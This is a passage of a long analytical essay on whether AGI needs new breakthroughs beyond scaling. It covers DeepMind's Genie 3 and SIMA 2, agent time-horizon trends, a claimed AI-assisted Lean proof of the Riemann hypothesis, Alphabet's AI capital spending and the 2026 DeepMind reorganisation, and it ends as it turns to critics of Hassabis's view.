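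Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world that a person or an AI agent can move around in. It starts from a text description and produces video one frame at a time:

x_{t+1} ~ p(x | x_1, …, x_t, a_1, …, a_t)

Here x_t is the frame at step t and a_t is the player's action at that step, such as walking forward or turning left. The formula means that Genie 3 draws each new frame from a probability distribution that depends on all earlier frames and actions. A conventional video game keeps a list of objects and their positions, but Genie 3 doesn't. If a player looks away from a tree and turns back, the tree is still there only because the model uses the earlier frames. Genie 3 generated 24 frames a second and kept a world consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute.

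SIMA 2 is an agent that acts in such worlds. Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues (2025), in *SIMA 2*, whose many co-authors include Hassabis and Shane Legg, built it on a Gemini model and trained it to play commercial video games. It receives the pixels on the screen and an instruction in ordinary language, and it responds with keyboard and mouse actions. The two systems can work in a loop:

1. Genie 3 generates a new world from a description.
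2. A Gemini model proposes a task, such as finding a particular object.
3. SIMA 2 chooses an action on the basis of the frame in front of it.
4. Genie 3 generates the next frame, given that action. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the attempt ends.
5. A Gemini model scores the attempt, and developers use the scored attempts to train the next version of SIMA 2.

Nobody has to design the world, write the tasks or demonstrate how to do them. In principle the supply of practice is unlimited, which would ease the shortage of data, one of the limits on scaling. SIMA 2 completed about 65% of its test tasks in the games it trained on, compared with about 31% for the first SIMA, and came fairly close to human players. It could also follow some instructions in games it had never seen.

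SIMA 2 had trouble with long, multi-step tasks. It also remembered little of what it had just done, because a longer context window would have made it too slow to play. Genie 3 allowed a narrow range of actions and could not run for hours. An agent that trains in a generated world also learns that world's mistakes. If Genie 3 gets the weight of a box wrong, or the Gemini model scores a failed attempt as a success, SIMA 2 will learn the wrong behavior.

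At Davos, Hassabis said he wanted robots that could imagine many possible courses of action from their current situation before choosing one, as MuZero does in board games. SIMA 2 instead practises in Genie 3's worlds, then acts without consulting them. To plan as MuZero does, it would have to generate dozens or hundreds of short videos for every decision, and small errors would build up from frame to frame. Google has built a good world model and a capable agent, but hasn't yet shown the agent using the model to plan at any length.

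### How long a task agents can complete

Software gives the best evidence on long tasks, because researchers can time how long a person takes and check whether the program works. The research group METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 METR put the best model's horizon at about one hour. By late 2026, agents were regularly finishing programming jobs that would take a skilled person a working day or longer.

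The four-year degree in Hassabis's example takes about 1,000 working days, which is ten doublings from one day. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months in 2024 and 2025. If growth continued at these rates, agents would reach 1,000 days between early 2030 and late 2032. This calculation deserves little weight, since no one has tested a model on a task of even one year, but it gives dates close to some of Hassabis's own forecasts for AGI without assuming any breakthrough.

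There are two good reasons to doubt the extrapolation. First, programming is unusually favourable to AI, since an agent can run its code and find out at once whether it works. Second, a person becomes more capable over a four-year degree, whereas an agent with frozen parameters would have to do the last month's work with the knowledge it had on the first day, plus any notes it had kept. Long-term planning may therefore depend on continual learning. If so, solving continual learning would also provide much of long-term planning, which is one way a single breakthrough could close several of Hassabis's gaps.

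METR's figure also describes tasks that a model completes only half the time. At an 80% success rate, the best model's horizon in March 2025 was about 15 minutes instead of an hour.

### Humanity's First Exam

At the New Delhi summit, Hassabis said that impressive systems could still sometimes fail at simple mathematics, which he gave as an example of jagged intelligence, according to Asia Business Daily. Nine months later, Google researchers measured the problem in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy and gave them to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

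The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the wording, the objects or the layout, as Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains. Kelly and colleagues could therefore measure three things:

| Measure | What a model has to do | Five best models |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | Answer a question correctly once | 96% to 98% |
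| Ceiling | Succeed at least once within a family's repeated tries | 100% |
| Floor | Succeed consistently across a family's repeats and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor, 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The five best models could do every kind of task in the exam at least some of the time, so their problem was applying their abilities reliably. Reliability matters most for agents, which take many steps in a row. If each step has a 97% chance of success and a single mistake ruins the task, an agent will get through 20 steps only 54% of the time. Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes.

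The scores understate how well models do on everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted questions on which a failure would look absurd. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but a floor of 86% does not imply that a leading model is unreliable on 14% of all easy tasks.

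Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, presumably because a model that misperceives an image at the start reasons from the wrong facts. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives examples of more persistent failures. One example is a question about whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf that has visible gaps. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian builds AI models and chose these examples to make a point, so they don't indicate how common such errors are. But sampling more answers and taking a vote wouldn't help a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, as it would a model that is right on three tries out of four.

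### The Einstein test

The two versions of Hassabis's Einstein Test are quite different. One tests whether a model with a 1911 cutoff could produce general relativity, and the other whether a model with a 1901 cutoff could produce Einstein's work of 1905. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, on which general relativity rests. A model with the 1911 cutoff could read this work and would have to complete the theory, mainly by finding the right mathematics of curved space. A model with the 1901 cutoff would have none of this work. It would have the experiments that failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, some of the equations that special relativity later used, and an essay by Henri Poincaré questioning what it means for two events to be simultaneous. It would have to connect these and give up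 the idea of absolute time.

Hassabis told Y Combinator that "maybe we should just run that test". It would be hard to run fairly, because the model could train only on writing from before the cutoff, and there is much less of that than modern web text. Suppose a clean collection came to 50 billion tokens. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the loss from limited data would be about 0.25, more than three times Chinchilla's 0.075. If such a model failed, it might be because it couldn't invent or because it had never learned to reason well. Einstein read far less than 50 billion tokens, so the test would measure efficient learning as well as invention.

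Passing the test could also be misleading, because the people running it know the answer and could reveal most of it with a question such as "what if the speed of light were the same for every observer?" A model that produced ten thousand theories, including relativity, would also need some way to pick out the right one.

Hassabis has made the same point about Go. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol startled professional players, but he wants a system that could invent Go itself, given only a description such as a beautiful game that takes five minutes to learn and several lifetimes to master. In April 2026 he said he had yet to see an AI system make a truly massive discovery. He suspected that this required a kind of reasoning by analogy that the systems lacked, or that they had but people did not yet know how to use.

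### The Riemann hypothesis

At Davos in January 2026, Hassabis discussed the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, several of which AI systems had helped to solve. He told Kantrowitz that this work was good to be doing but "far, far from" true invention or what Srinivasa Ramanujan could do. Ramanujan was famous for writing down remarkable formulas that other people then had to prove.

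Ten months later, on 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which together govern how the prime numbers are spread out, lie on a single line. Aaronson (2026) noted that day, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that AI had already proved a weaker result, that no zero was more than 3/8 away from the line.

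Alpöge published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that the code states the hypothesis correctly, compiles, proves that exact statement and passes several independent proof checkers.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came sooner than Hassabis expected. In April he had told Y Combinator that AI was "maybe" a couple of years from solving it or another Millennium Prize problem. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that forecasts a week earlier had still pointed to 2035.

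The proof still falls short of Hassabis's standard, though. In the same answer, he said that solving the Riemann hypothesis would be amazing, but that it would be another level harder to come up with new Millennium problems that top mathematicians thought worth a lifetime of effort. He said this seven months before the proof, so he did not set the standard in response to it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37. Move 37 was a surprising move in an existing game, so Hassabis could accept the comparison and still ask for a system that can invent a game like Go.

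He also has a good explanation of why proof should come before conjecture. He told Y Combinator that AI methods work best on problems with a vast space of possibilities, a clear objective, and plenty of data or a simulator to generate it. Proving a stated theorem in Lean meets all three conditions, since the checker determines unambiguously whether each attempt is correct. No checker can determine whether a new conjecture is deep, which mathematicians learn over decades by finding out what it leads to.

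How much credit the model deserves is also uncertain. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work. Quanta contrasted this with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in that release. Expert guidance is therefore not always necessary for solving open problems, although people still posed them.

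The strongest objection to Hassabis's view is that the line between solving and inventing is blurred. Mathematicians have often had to invent new concepts to solve old problems. In the 19th century Ernst Kummer developed his theory of ideal numbers partly through work related to Fermat's Last Theorem, and the theory became more important than many of the results he was after. If Claude's proof contains ideas of that quality, the model has done some of what Ramanujan did, even though Riemann posed the question. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument drew on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof could therefore be a brilliant new synthesis or an enormous assembly of known techniques.

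The Lean check shows that the theorem is true, but nobody can tell yet whether the proof contains a new theory, because nobody has read it. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

Physics may provide a more direct test, because Hassabis asked at Davos for a new theory of physics. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems also helped to produce a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity that November. Such a candidate has to agree with known physics and predict something that experiments can confirm, and no equivalent of Lean can check that in a day. VentureBeat also noted that people were still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies.

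Hassabis allows that this division of labour may be all that invention requires. He told Y Combinator that existing systems might invent something like Go if a brilliant, creative person used them, in which case "there's nothing missing" and people had been using them wrongly. Alpöge's months with Claude look rather like that. Such an invention would be a great joint achievement, but Hassabis defines AGI by what the system can do, and a system that needs Alpöge's help does not yet have all the abilities Alpöge brings to the work.

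### Which gaps are closing, and how

Scaling has done least for continual learning. A model with ten times the parameters still has fixed weights once it is released, and it costs more to retrain. Closing this gap will almost certainly take a new method, since existing ones have worked only in small models or have stored the new knowledge outside the network. If Hassabis is right that one big idea is missing, it is most likely to be here. The new method might still be a modest scientific advance. If companies could cheaply retrain a model every night on a well-chosen selection of the day's events, that might be good enough in practice, and believers in pure scaling could fairly claim that no breakthrough had been necessary.

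Memory within a single task is improving through longer context windows, which developers have achieved with engineering and spending, and through designs such as Titans, which are meant to make long windows unnecessary. World models have improved mostly through larger video models and more data, but using them to plan still needs a method. Agents can already carry out much longer tasks than they could in early 2025 because of bigger models and more reinforcement learning, so known methods seem to be closing the gap in planning for software tasks. There is hardly any evidence on plans that last years and depend on learning along the way.

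Reliability on text is also improving with better models and longer reasoning. Vision is the exception, and more reasoning does little for it. It is unclear whether more visual training data would be enough or models need a different way of processing images.

Invention is the hardest of these to assess. AI has gone from Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis within a year using known methods, which makes Hassabis's remark in January that systems were "nowhere near" the highest creativity look too confident. But all of that progress was on questions people had already asked. The evidence he wants would be an AI-generated conjecture that mathematicians chose to spend years on. Even if a model wrote one tomorrow, they would need some of those years to recognise its importance.

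## What Google DeepMind spent on scaling Gemini

While Hassabis was telling interviewers that scaling would probably not be enough for AGI, his employer was scaling as fast as almost anyone. Google's parent company, Alphabet, plans to spend about $200 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, six times what it spent in 2023. This is only limited evidence that Google believes scaling will be enough, because only part of the money pays for Gemini, only part of that pays for training, and some of the training tests new ideas.

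### From Gopher to a single model family

DeepMind came late to large language models, announcing Gopher in December 2021, a year and a half after GPT-3, and Chinchilla the following March. In DeepMind's first big experiment in scaling language models, Jack Rae and the rest of the Gopher team compared models of several sizes. Increasing model size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising toxic language, and less with logic and mathematics, which gave some early support to the idea that scale helps some abilities much more than others.

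Meanwhile, Google was training its own language models. In April 2022, a week after the Chinchilla paper came out, Google researchers published PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. By the usual approximation, C ≈ 6ND, training PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, over four times as many as Chinchilla. But PaLM had only 1.4 training tokens per parameter, compared with Chinchilla's 20. With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts that a smaller model trained on more text could have reached PaLM's loss with about 40% less compute. The figure is rough because the two teams used different data, but it gives an idea of how much compute Google lost by having two groups learn the same lessons separately.

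The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain in April 2023 ended this duplication. Hassabis told Stebbings in April 2026 that the company had combined its resources to build the biggest models it could, "rather than having two or three versions around the company", according to Versolexis. The merger was therefore partly a decision to scale, because even with no new chips, a single model family could have the compute that several had shared.

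### Gemini 1 to Gemini 4

Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023. According to the Gemini technical report, the team used the Chinchilla method to decide how many tokens to train the largest models on, and trained the smaller ones for longer so that they would take little compute to run. Hassabis told Patel that Gemini 1 used roughly as much compute as GPT-4 was rumoured to have used, or slightly more. A common estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 34 times Chinchilla's total.

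Patel asked why Google didn't make the model ten times bigger straight away if scaling worked. Hassabis gave practical reasons, including how much compute fits in one data centre and how hard it is to spread a training run across several, which would have limited even a lab that fully believed in scaling.

Google attributed the improvements in the next versions of Gemini to several causes. In February 2024 it said that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a mid-sized model, performed about as well as the largest Gemini 1 model while using less compute. Gemini 1.5 had a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. When Google released Gemini 2.5 in March 2025, it credited a much better base model, produced by pre-training, and improved post-training.

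When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, wrote on X that its improvement came simply from better pre-training and post-training. He disputed the popular belief that scaling was over, saying that the gain over Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen and that there were "no walls in sight". Hassabis was slightly more guarded the next month. He told Hannah Fry that returns lay somewhere between exponential growth and a plateau, and that the gains in Gemini 3 were "well worth the investment", according to Versolexis.

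Gemini 3 is good evidence that pre-training had not stalled, but much weaker evidence for pure scaling, because Google did not publish the model's parameter count, number of training tokens or compute. "Better pre-training" could mean a bigger run, cleaner data or a more efficient design, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. Vinyals also pointed to gains that don't depend only on more chips, calling post-training a "total greenfield" with lots of room for better algorithms.

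Gemini 3 put Google ahead of its rivals only briefly. The next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed its June 2026 launch target (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). In August, Hassabis told staff that the company was making "great progress" on new models, including Gemini 4, which Google has since released.

### Alphabet's capital spending

Capital spending is what a company pays for long-lasting assets, such as land, buildings, servers and chips. Alphabet's capital spending in 2023 was $32.3 billion, according to its annual report. Fortune (2026) reports the totals for 2024 and 2025, and S&P Global (2026) reports the plan for 2026 as Alphabet revised it in July.

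| Year | Capital spending | Change from the year before | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $32.3 billion | +2% | 10% |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion | +63% | 15% |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion | +74% | 23% |
| 2026 (plan) | $195–205 billion | +113% to +124% | 40% in the third quarter |

Alphabet's 2026 spending plan surprised investors. The company first announced a range of $175–185 billion, when analysts had expected $119.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026). It later raised the range twice and told investors to expect a further increase in 2027. The current plan is $19–29 billion more than Alphabet spent in the previous three years combined.

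Rijo (2026) calculated in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet had spent $132 billion by the end of September, which leaves $63–73 billion for the last quarter. In the third quarter, capital spending was 121% of the cash from Alphabet's operations. The company borrowed $28.7 billion by selling notes and raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares. Alphabet is no longer paying for this out of spare cash, so its executives must be fairly confident of a return.

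### How much of it trains Gemini

Most of this spending is for AI in some sense. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Anat Ashkenazi said the "overwhelming majority" of the quarter's $35.7 billion went on technical infrastructure to support AI opportunities across the company. About 60% of the infrastructure money went on servers, and the rest on data centres and networking equipment. She didn't give an exact share for AI, and a server bought for AI may do many kinds of work.

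Training Gemini is only one of the things Alphabet's 2026 budget pays for. MarketBeat reported that the budget covers computing for Google DeepMind, improvements to Search and advertising, demand from cloud customers, and Other Bets, the group of Alphabet businesses that includes the robotaxi company Waymo. Cloud customers could account for much of it. Google Cloud's revenue grew 63% in a year, to $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its backlog of signed contracts reached $462 billion. Some of those customers are AI labs that train their own models on Google's chips.

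Answering users also takes a great deal of compute. In April 2026 Google's models were processing more than 16 billion tokens a minute, or about 23 trillion a day, for customers who connect to them directly. Processing a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so one day of this traffic would use as much compute as training a model of the same size on 7.7 trillion tokens, over five times as many as Chinchilla was trained on. This estimate is crude because the traffic goes to models of different sizes and Google can avoid repeating some of the work. But it also leaves out everyone who uses Gemini through Google's own app or Search.

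Much of Alphabet's 2026 capital spending will also pay for later models, because the company will use many of the chips and buildings it buys this year for years. Depreciation, the accounting charge for equipment wearing out, was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, while capital spending was $51.4 billion. But capital spending excludes the computing capacity that Alphabet has been renting from other cloud providers, at higher cost, according to S&P Global.

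In April Google introduced two versions of its latest AI chip, one for training models and one for running them. If Alphabet reported how much it spent on each, outsiders could start to estimate how much it spends on training, but they still would not know how much of that was for Gemini.

### Half scaling, half innovation

In February 2024, Hassabis told Patel that half of his lab's effort went into scaling and half into inventing the next architectures and algorithms. In December 2025, he told Fry that the split was 50% scaling and 50% innovation.

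Hassabis did not say whether he meant people, money or compute, and Google has not published a figure for any of them. The split could vary widely depending on the measure. If half of a lab's researchers worked on scaling but used 90% of its chips, the split would be 50-50 by headcount and 90-10 by compute. Hassabis introduced the figure both times with "you can think of", so he probably meant it as a rough picture.

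Hassabis's split seems least likely to refer to compute. Alphabet's annual capital spending almost tripled between 2023 and 2025, while his description of the split stayed the same. If he meant compute, the compute used for new ideas would have had to grow as fast as the compute used for scaling. That could have happened, but a constant ratio is easier to explain if he was describing how the lab organises its researchers.

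Some of the work is also hard to assign to one half or the other. Hassabis told Kantrowitz at Davos that he counts routine innovation as part of scaling. Research on a design like the one in Gemini 1.5, which gets the same quality from less compute, could reasonably count toward either half.

### Why new ideas need so many chips

Researchers need a lot of compute to test new ideas as well as to scale existing ones. Hassabis told Stebbings that "the cloud is our workbench." So even if Google published its compute budget, the total would not show how much its leaders believed in pure scaling.

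He had made a stronger version of this point to Patel in 2024. He said that some ideas fail in a small model but work in a larger one, and that these are the more valuable ones. If so, researchers who screen ideas with cheap tests on small models would discard some of the best ones.

In a hypothetical example, the final training run for a new model uses 100 units of compute. Researchers first test 200 ideas at 1% of full scale each, which uses 200 units, and then test the best ten at 10% each, which uses another 100. The experiments use three times as much compute as the final run, and perhaps only two or three of the ideas end up in the model.

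The best public estimate of such a split is for OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments, trial runs and unreleased models. Only a minority paid for the final training runs of released models, even though OpenAI is the company most people associate with scaling. Google may divide its compute differently.

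This doesn't mean that most research compute goes towards breakthroughs. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models for the Chinchilla paper to study how to scale. A lab that believed in pure scaling would run plenty of experiments like that, and could easily buy as many chips as a lab searching for a replacement for the transformer.

### Does the spending contradict him?

Hassabis thinks AGI will need both large models and a breakthrough, so heavy spending on scaling is consistent with his claim. He told Axios that developers must push scaling to the maximum.

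His own odds are also a reason to scale. In April 2026 he put the chance that something big was missing at about 50%. If nothing is missing, the lab that scales best may get to AGI first. If something is missing, he thinks a lab will still need a large model to add it to. Scaling is therefore useful either way, while new ideas are essential only if something is missing, though they could speed up progress even if nothing is. By this reasoning, half the lab's effort seems like more than innovation warrants.

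The spending is also weak evidence about Hassabis's views because he did not decide most of it. Alphabet's executives set the budget, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in the *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that the 2026 plan would "meet customer demand" and take advantage of growing opportunities. Alphabet could justify building data centres for paying customers without any view on AGI. Two sources also told Reuters that Hassabis had handed the close management of Gemini to his deputies soon after getting the project started in 2023 (Cai, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, 2026).

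The spending therefore makes more sense as a hedge than as a contradiction of Hassabis's claim. But a lab could call its spending a hedge whether it put 30% or 95% of its compute into scaling, so the label doesn't show how seriously Google DeepMind took the need for breakthroughs. Whether it kept funding research that was unlikely to improve the next Gemini would be better evidence.

There is some evidence that Google DeepMind funded research as if scaling might not be enough. Cai reported that it pursued a wider range of projects under Hassabis than its rivals did. 财联社's *谷歌AI急了！从创始人下场督战到DeepMind大洗牌，Gemini能否实现突围？* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said staff had considerable freedom to do research not directly connected with training Gemini. World models such as Genie 3 are what one would expect from a lab that thought language models might not be enough. But Hassabis has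 always wanted to use AI for science, and he might have funded AlphaFold and its successors even if he had thought scaling was certain to reach AGI.

### Who gains if AGI needs new science

Hassabis benefits if people believe that AGI needs more breakthroughs, because that belief gives scientists a reason to join his lab and investors a reason to think that rivals with less research behind them will fall behind. He told Fry that his lab had "the broadest and deepest research bench", and that he liked it when "the terrain gets harder", because world-class engineering would no longer be enough.

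In April 2026 Hassabis told Stebbings that Google Brain, Google Research or DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind the modern AI industry. There is no agreed list to check this against, and the figure depends heavily on what counts as a breakthrough. The transformer and AlphaGo, his usual examples, both came from these labs, but OpenAI produced GPT-3 and the first reasoning model. Google's share is higher if those two count only as scaling and refinement, but then two of the biggest advances in recent AI needed no breakthrough, which is a point in favour of pure scaling.

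The argument from interest is weaker than it looks, because Google would also do well if scaling were enough. In 2024 Hassabis told Patel that he expected Google to have "the most compute by far" of any research lab that year. If he only wanted to flatter his company, he could just as easily have said that compute was all that mattered. Still, his forecast that AGI needs both scaling and invention is the one that suits Google best, since few rivals can claim to be strong in both.

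Hassabis has also held some version of this view for a long time. In 2018, before the race to build chatbots, he thought AI needed far more breakthroughs than he now thinks it needs. DeepMind was already promoting itself as a research lab, so he had an interest in that forecast too, but he did not invent it to answer OpenAI. Between January and April 2026, he seemed to lower the odds that more breakthroughs were necessary, which he had little reason to do if he wanted to promote his researchers. If anything, that makes the later figure more credible.

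Having a stake in a forecast is a reason to give someone's word less weight, but it doesn't affect whether the forecast is true. Anyone who discounts Hassabis's claim for that reason should also discount the claim that scaling is enough when it comes from the heads of labs whose main advantage is money and chips.

### The August 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Pichai and Hassabis announced that Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, would take over running the lab from Hassabis. Kavukcuoglu had worked there for 13 years and started its deep learning team. ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying that Kavukcuoglu would be responsible for "all aspects of model development", for the lab's research, and for the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. He became a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and nobody took over Hassabis's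 title of chief executive.

Hassabis explained the change by saying that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted "the time and space to focus on the big picture". Pichai said the change would let Hassabis concentrate on the future of AGI and on scientific discovery.

The change affected Gemini less than it affected the rest of the research. Five sources told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had already been overseeing model development for more than a year. Pichai had also made him Google's chief AI architect in 2025, with the job of building Gemini into the company's products. He now also runs the other research projects, which compete with Gemini for people and chips.

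When the announcement came, Google had postponed its new flagship model by two months, to August, after internal tests showed that it still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, according to two of the Reuters sources. 财联社 reported that people familiar with the matter blamed limited compute and disagreements among Gemini's leaders, which had left coding short of resources. Alphabet had spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in the previous quarter. If Gemini's developers were still short of compute, the company's total spending is a poor guide to how much they had. Senior managers in Google's cloud division, which needs the same chips for its customers, hoped that Kavukcuoglu's appointment would ease tensions with DeepMind over who got them.

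Several of Google's best-known researchers had left or were leaving. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was starting Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Vinyals and Quoc Le, to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Alphabet invested in the company and agreed to supply computing. Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer and another of Gemini's leaders, had gone to OpenAI. Nolan reported that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, had gone to Anthropic. Google still employs many researchers, but these departures weaken the argument that it is the lab most likely to find whatever is missing, since two of the people who left had helped make the kind of breakthrough Hassabis likes to cite.

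Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had also spent months urging key staff to commit fully to Gemini, two people told Cai. One of them said Brin was steering resources towards recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help. At a meeting the day after the announcement, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that day-to-day work would stay the same, but that several non-technical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure.

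Some staff worried that the lab would lose its protection from commercial demands, 财联社 reported. If Kavukcuoglu moves researchers from open-ended projects to Gemini, Hassabis's claim that the lab gives half its effort to innovation may stop being true. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because Google has never published the numbers behind that claim.

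## Those who disagree: scaling is enough, or language models are a dead end

Hassabis has critics on both sides. Some leaders of rival labs think known methods will reach AGI with enough compute, while Yann LeCun thinks no amount of compute will get a language model there. Several people with a reputation for believing in scaling, however, also expect new methods.

### The Bitter Lesson

Arguments that scaling is enough often go back to "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay Richard Sutton published online in March 2019. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In several fields, he wrote, researchers built their own knowledge of a problem into programs. This helped at first, but then progress stalled, and simpler methods that could use more computing power overtook those programs. In speech recognition,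 programs that learned statistics from recordings beat programs based on expert knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In chess, the computer that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game.

Sutton's examples are strong evidence against relying on hand-built knowledge, but weaker evidence for pure scaling, because somebody had to invent each winning method before anyone could scale it. A new algorithm for continual learning would fit Sutton's lesson if it was general and improved with more compute.

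*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Shane Legg co-wrote, adds that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, even with more compute. It attributes the big gains to more efficient search, through better initial guesses and learned estimates of which paths are worth following. AlphaZero is an example.

Sutton himself doesn't think language models are the method to scale. He told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that they learn what a person would say, while an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen. He said they have no goal in the world, so they can't learn from what happens there that they were wrong. He granted that they use enormous amounts of compute, but said they also absorb enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which he thought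 would be another case of the bitter lesson.

Sutton's objection applies less to reasoning models, which have a goal during training. But that training stops before release, and he wants agents that keep learning.

### "The Game is Over!"

The best-known statement of the scaling view came from DeepMind. In May 2022 the lab published Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. When a technology journalist wrote that Gato brought AGI no closer, Nando de Freitas, a research director at the lab, replied on Twitter, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!"

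De Freitas then said that models still had to become bigger, safer and faster, with "smarter memory", more kinds of input and innovative data. He called these "scaling challenges" and said that solving them would deliver AGI. He also said that some research was still necessary, and gave the example of S4, a neural network design that handles long sequences more efficiently than a transformer does.

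Genewein and colleagues mention the same design, but in their section on paradigm shifts and evolutions, separately from scaling. De Freitas and Hassabis, who both have better memory on their lists, may therefore have disagreed more about terminology than about what to build.

### Amodei, Altman and Brockman

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a more developed version of the argument. In February 2026 he told Patel that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, called "the Big Blob of Compute". He thinks clever techniques matter much less than a few basic inputs, mainly compute, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that still works at larger scales. Next-token prediction is one such objective, and reinforcement learning provides others. He said continual learning might not be a barrier, because models that generalise well and hold a lot in context may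 not need it.

Amodei had debated Hassabis at Davos the month before. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he expected developers to build models that are good at coding and AI research, then use them to build the next generation faster. He thought models might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. Chip manufacturing and training time would slow the loop, but he found it very hard to see how the whole process could take more than a few years. This argument can hold even if AGI needs another breakthrough, because the models might find it.

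Hassabis replied that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a computer can check the results, whereas a chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction. He thought AI might still need "one or two missing ingredients" before it could pose a good question. He also said nobody knew whether AI could complete the self-improvement loop without a person involved. The Riemann proof later that year is equally consistent with his distinction and with Amodei's optimism.

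Kantrowitz told Hassabis that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted everyone to agree that AI had "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis replied "absolutely not", and said that AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". He also suggested that a company that really expected AGI soon wouldn't bother with advertising. That is a poor argument, because a lab might need advertising revenue to pay for the compute to reach AGI.

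By July 2026 Altman was saying that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6 was near the threshold, 龙 reported in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. But he doesn't claim that scaling alone is enough. In another interview that month, summarised by the Chinese outlet 智东西, he said that progress would require better algorithms as well as more data centres and energy, and that OpenAI had badly underestimated how much compute it would need.

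Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, comes closest to the view that scaling alone is enough. In April 2026 he said the debate about how far text models could go was settled and that "it is going to go to AGI", according to Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI had just given up video generation to concentrate on its language models, while Google DeepMind was still investing in video and world models. In July he argued that compute would ultimately decide the AI race (Kantrowitz (2026), in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). But The Decoder's *GPT reasoning models have "line of sight" to AGI* makes clear that his claim about text models referred to reasoning models, which already included the biggest change in training since GPT-3.

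Bob McGrew, who used to lead research at OpenAI, says in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* that the ideas needed for AGI are all in place. But he expected pre-training to bring diminishing returns and reasoning to drive progress in 2025.

### The "AGI era"

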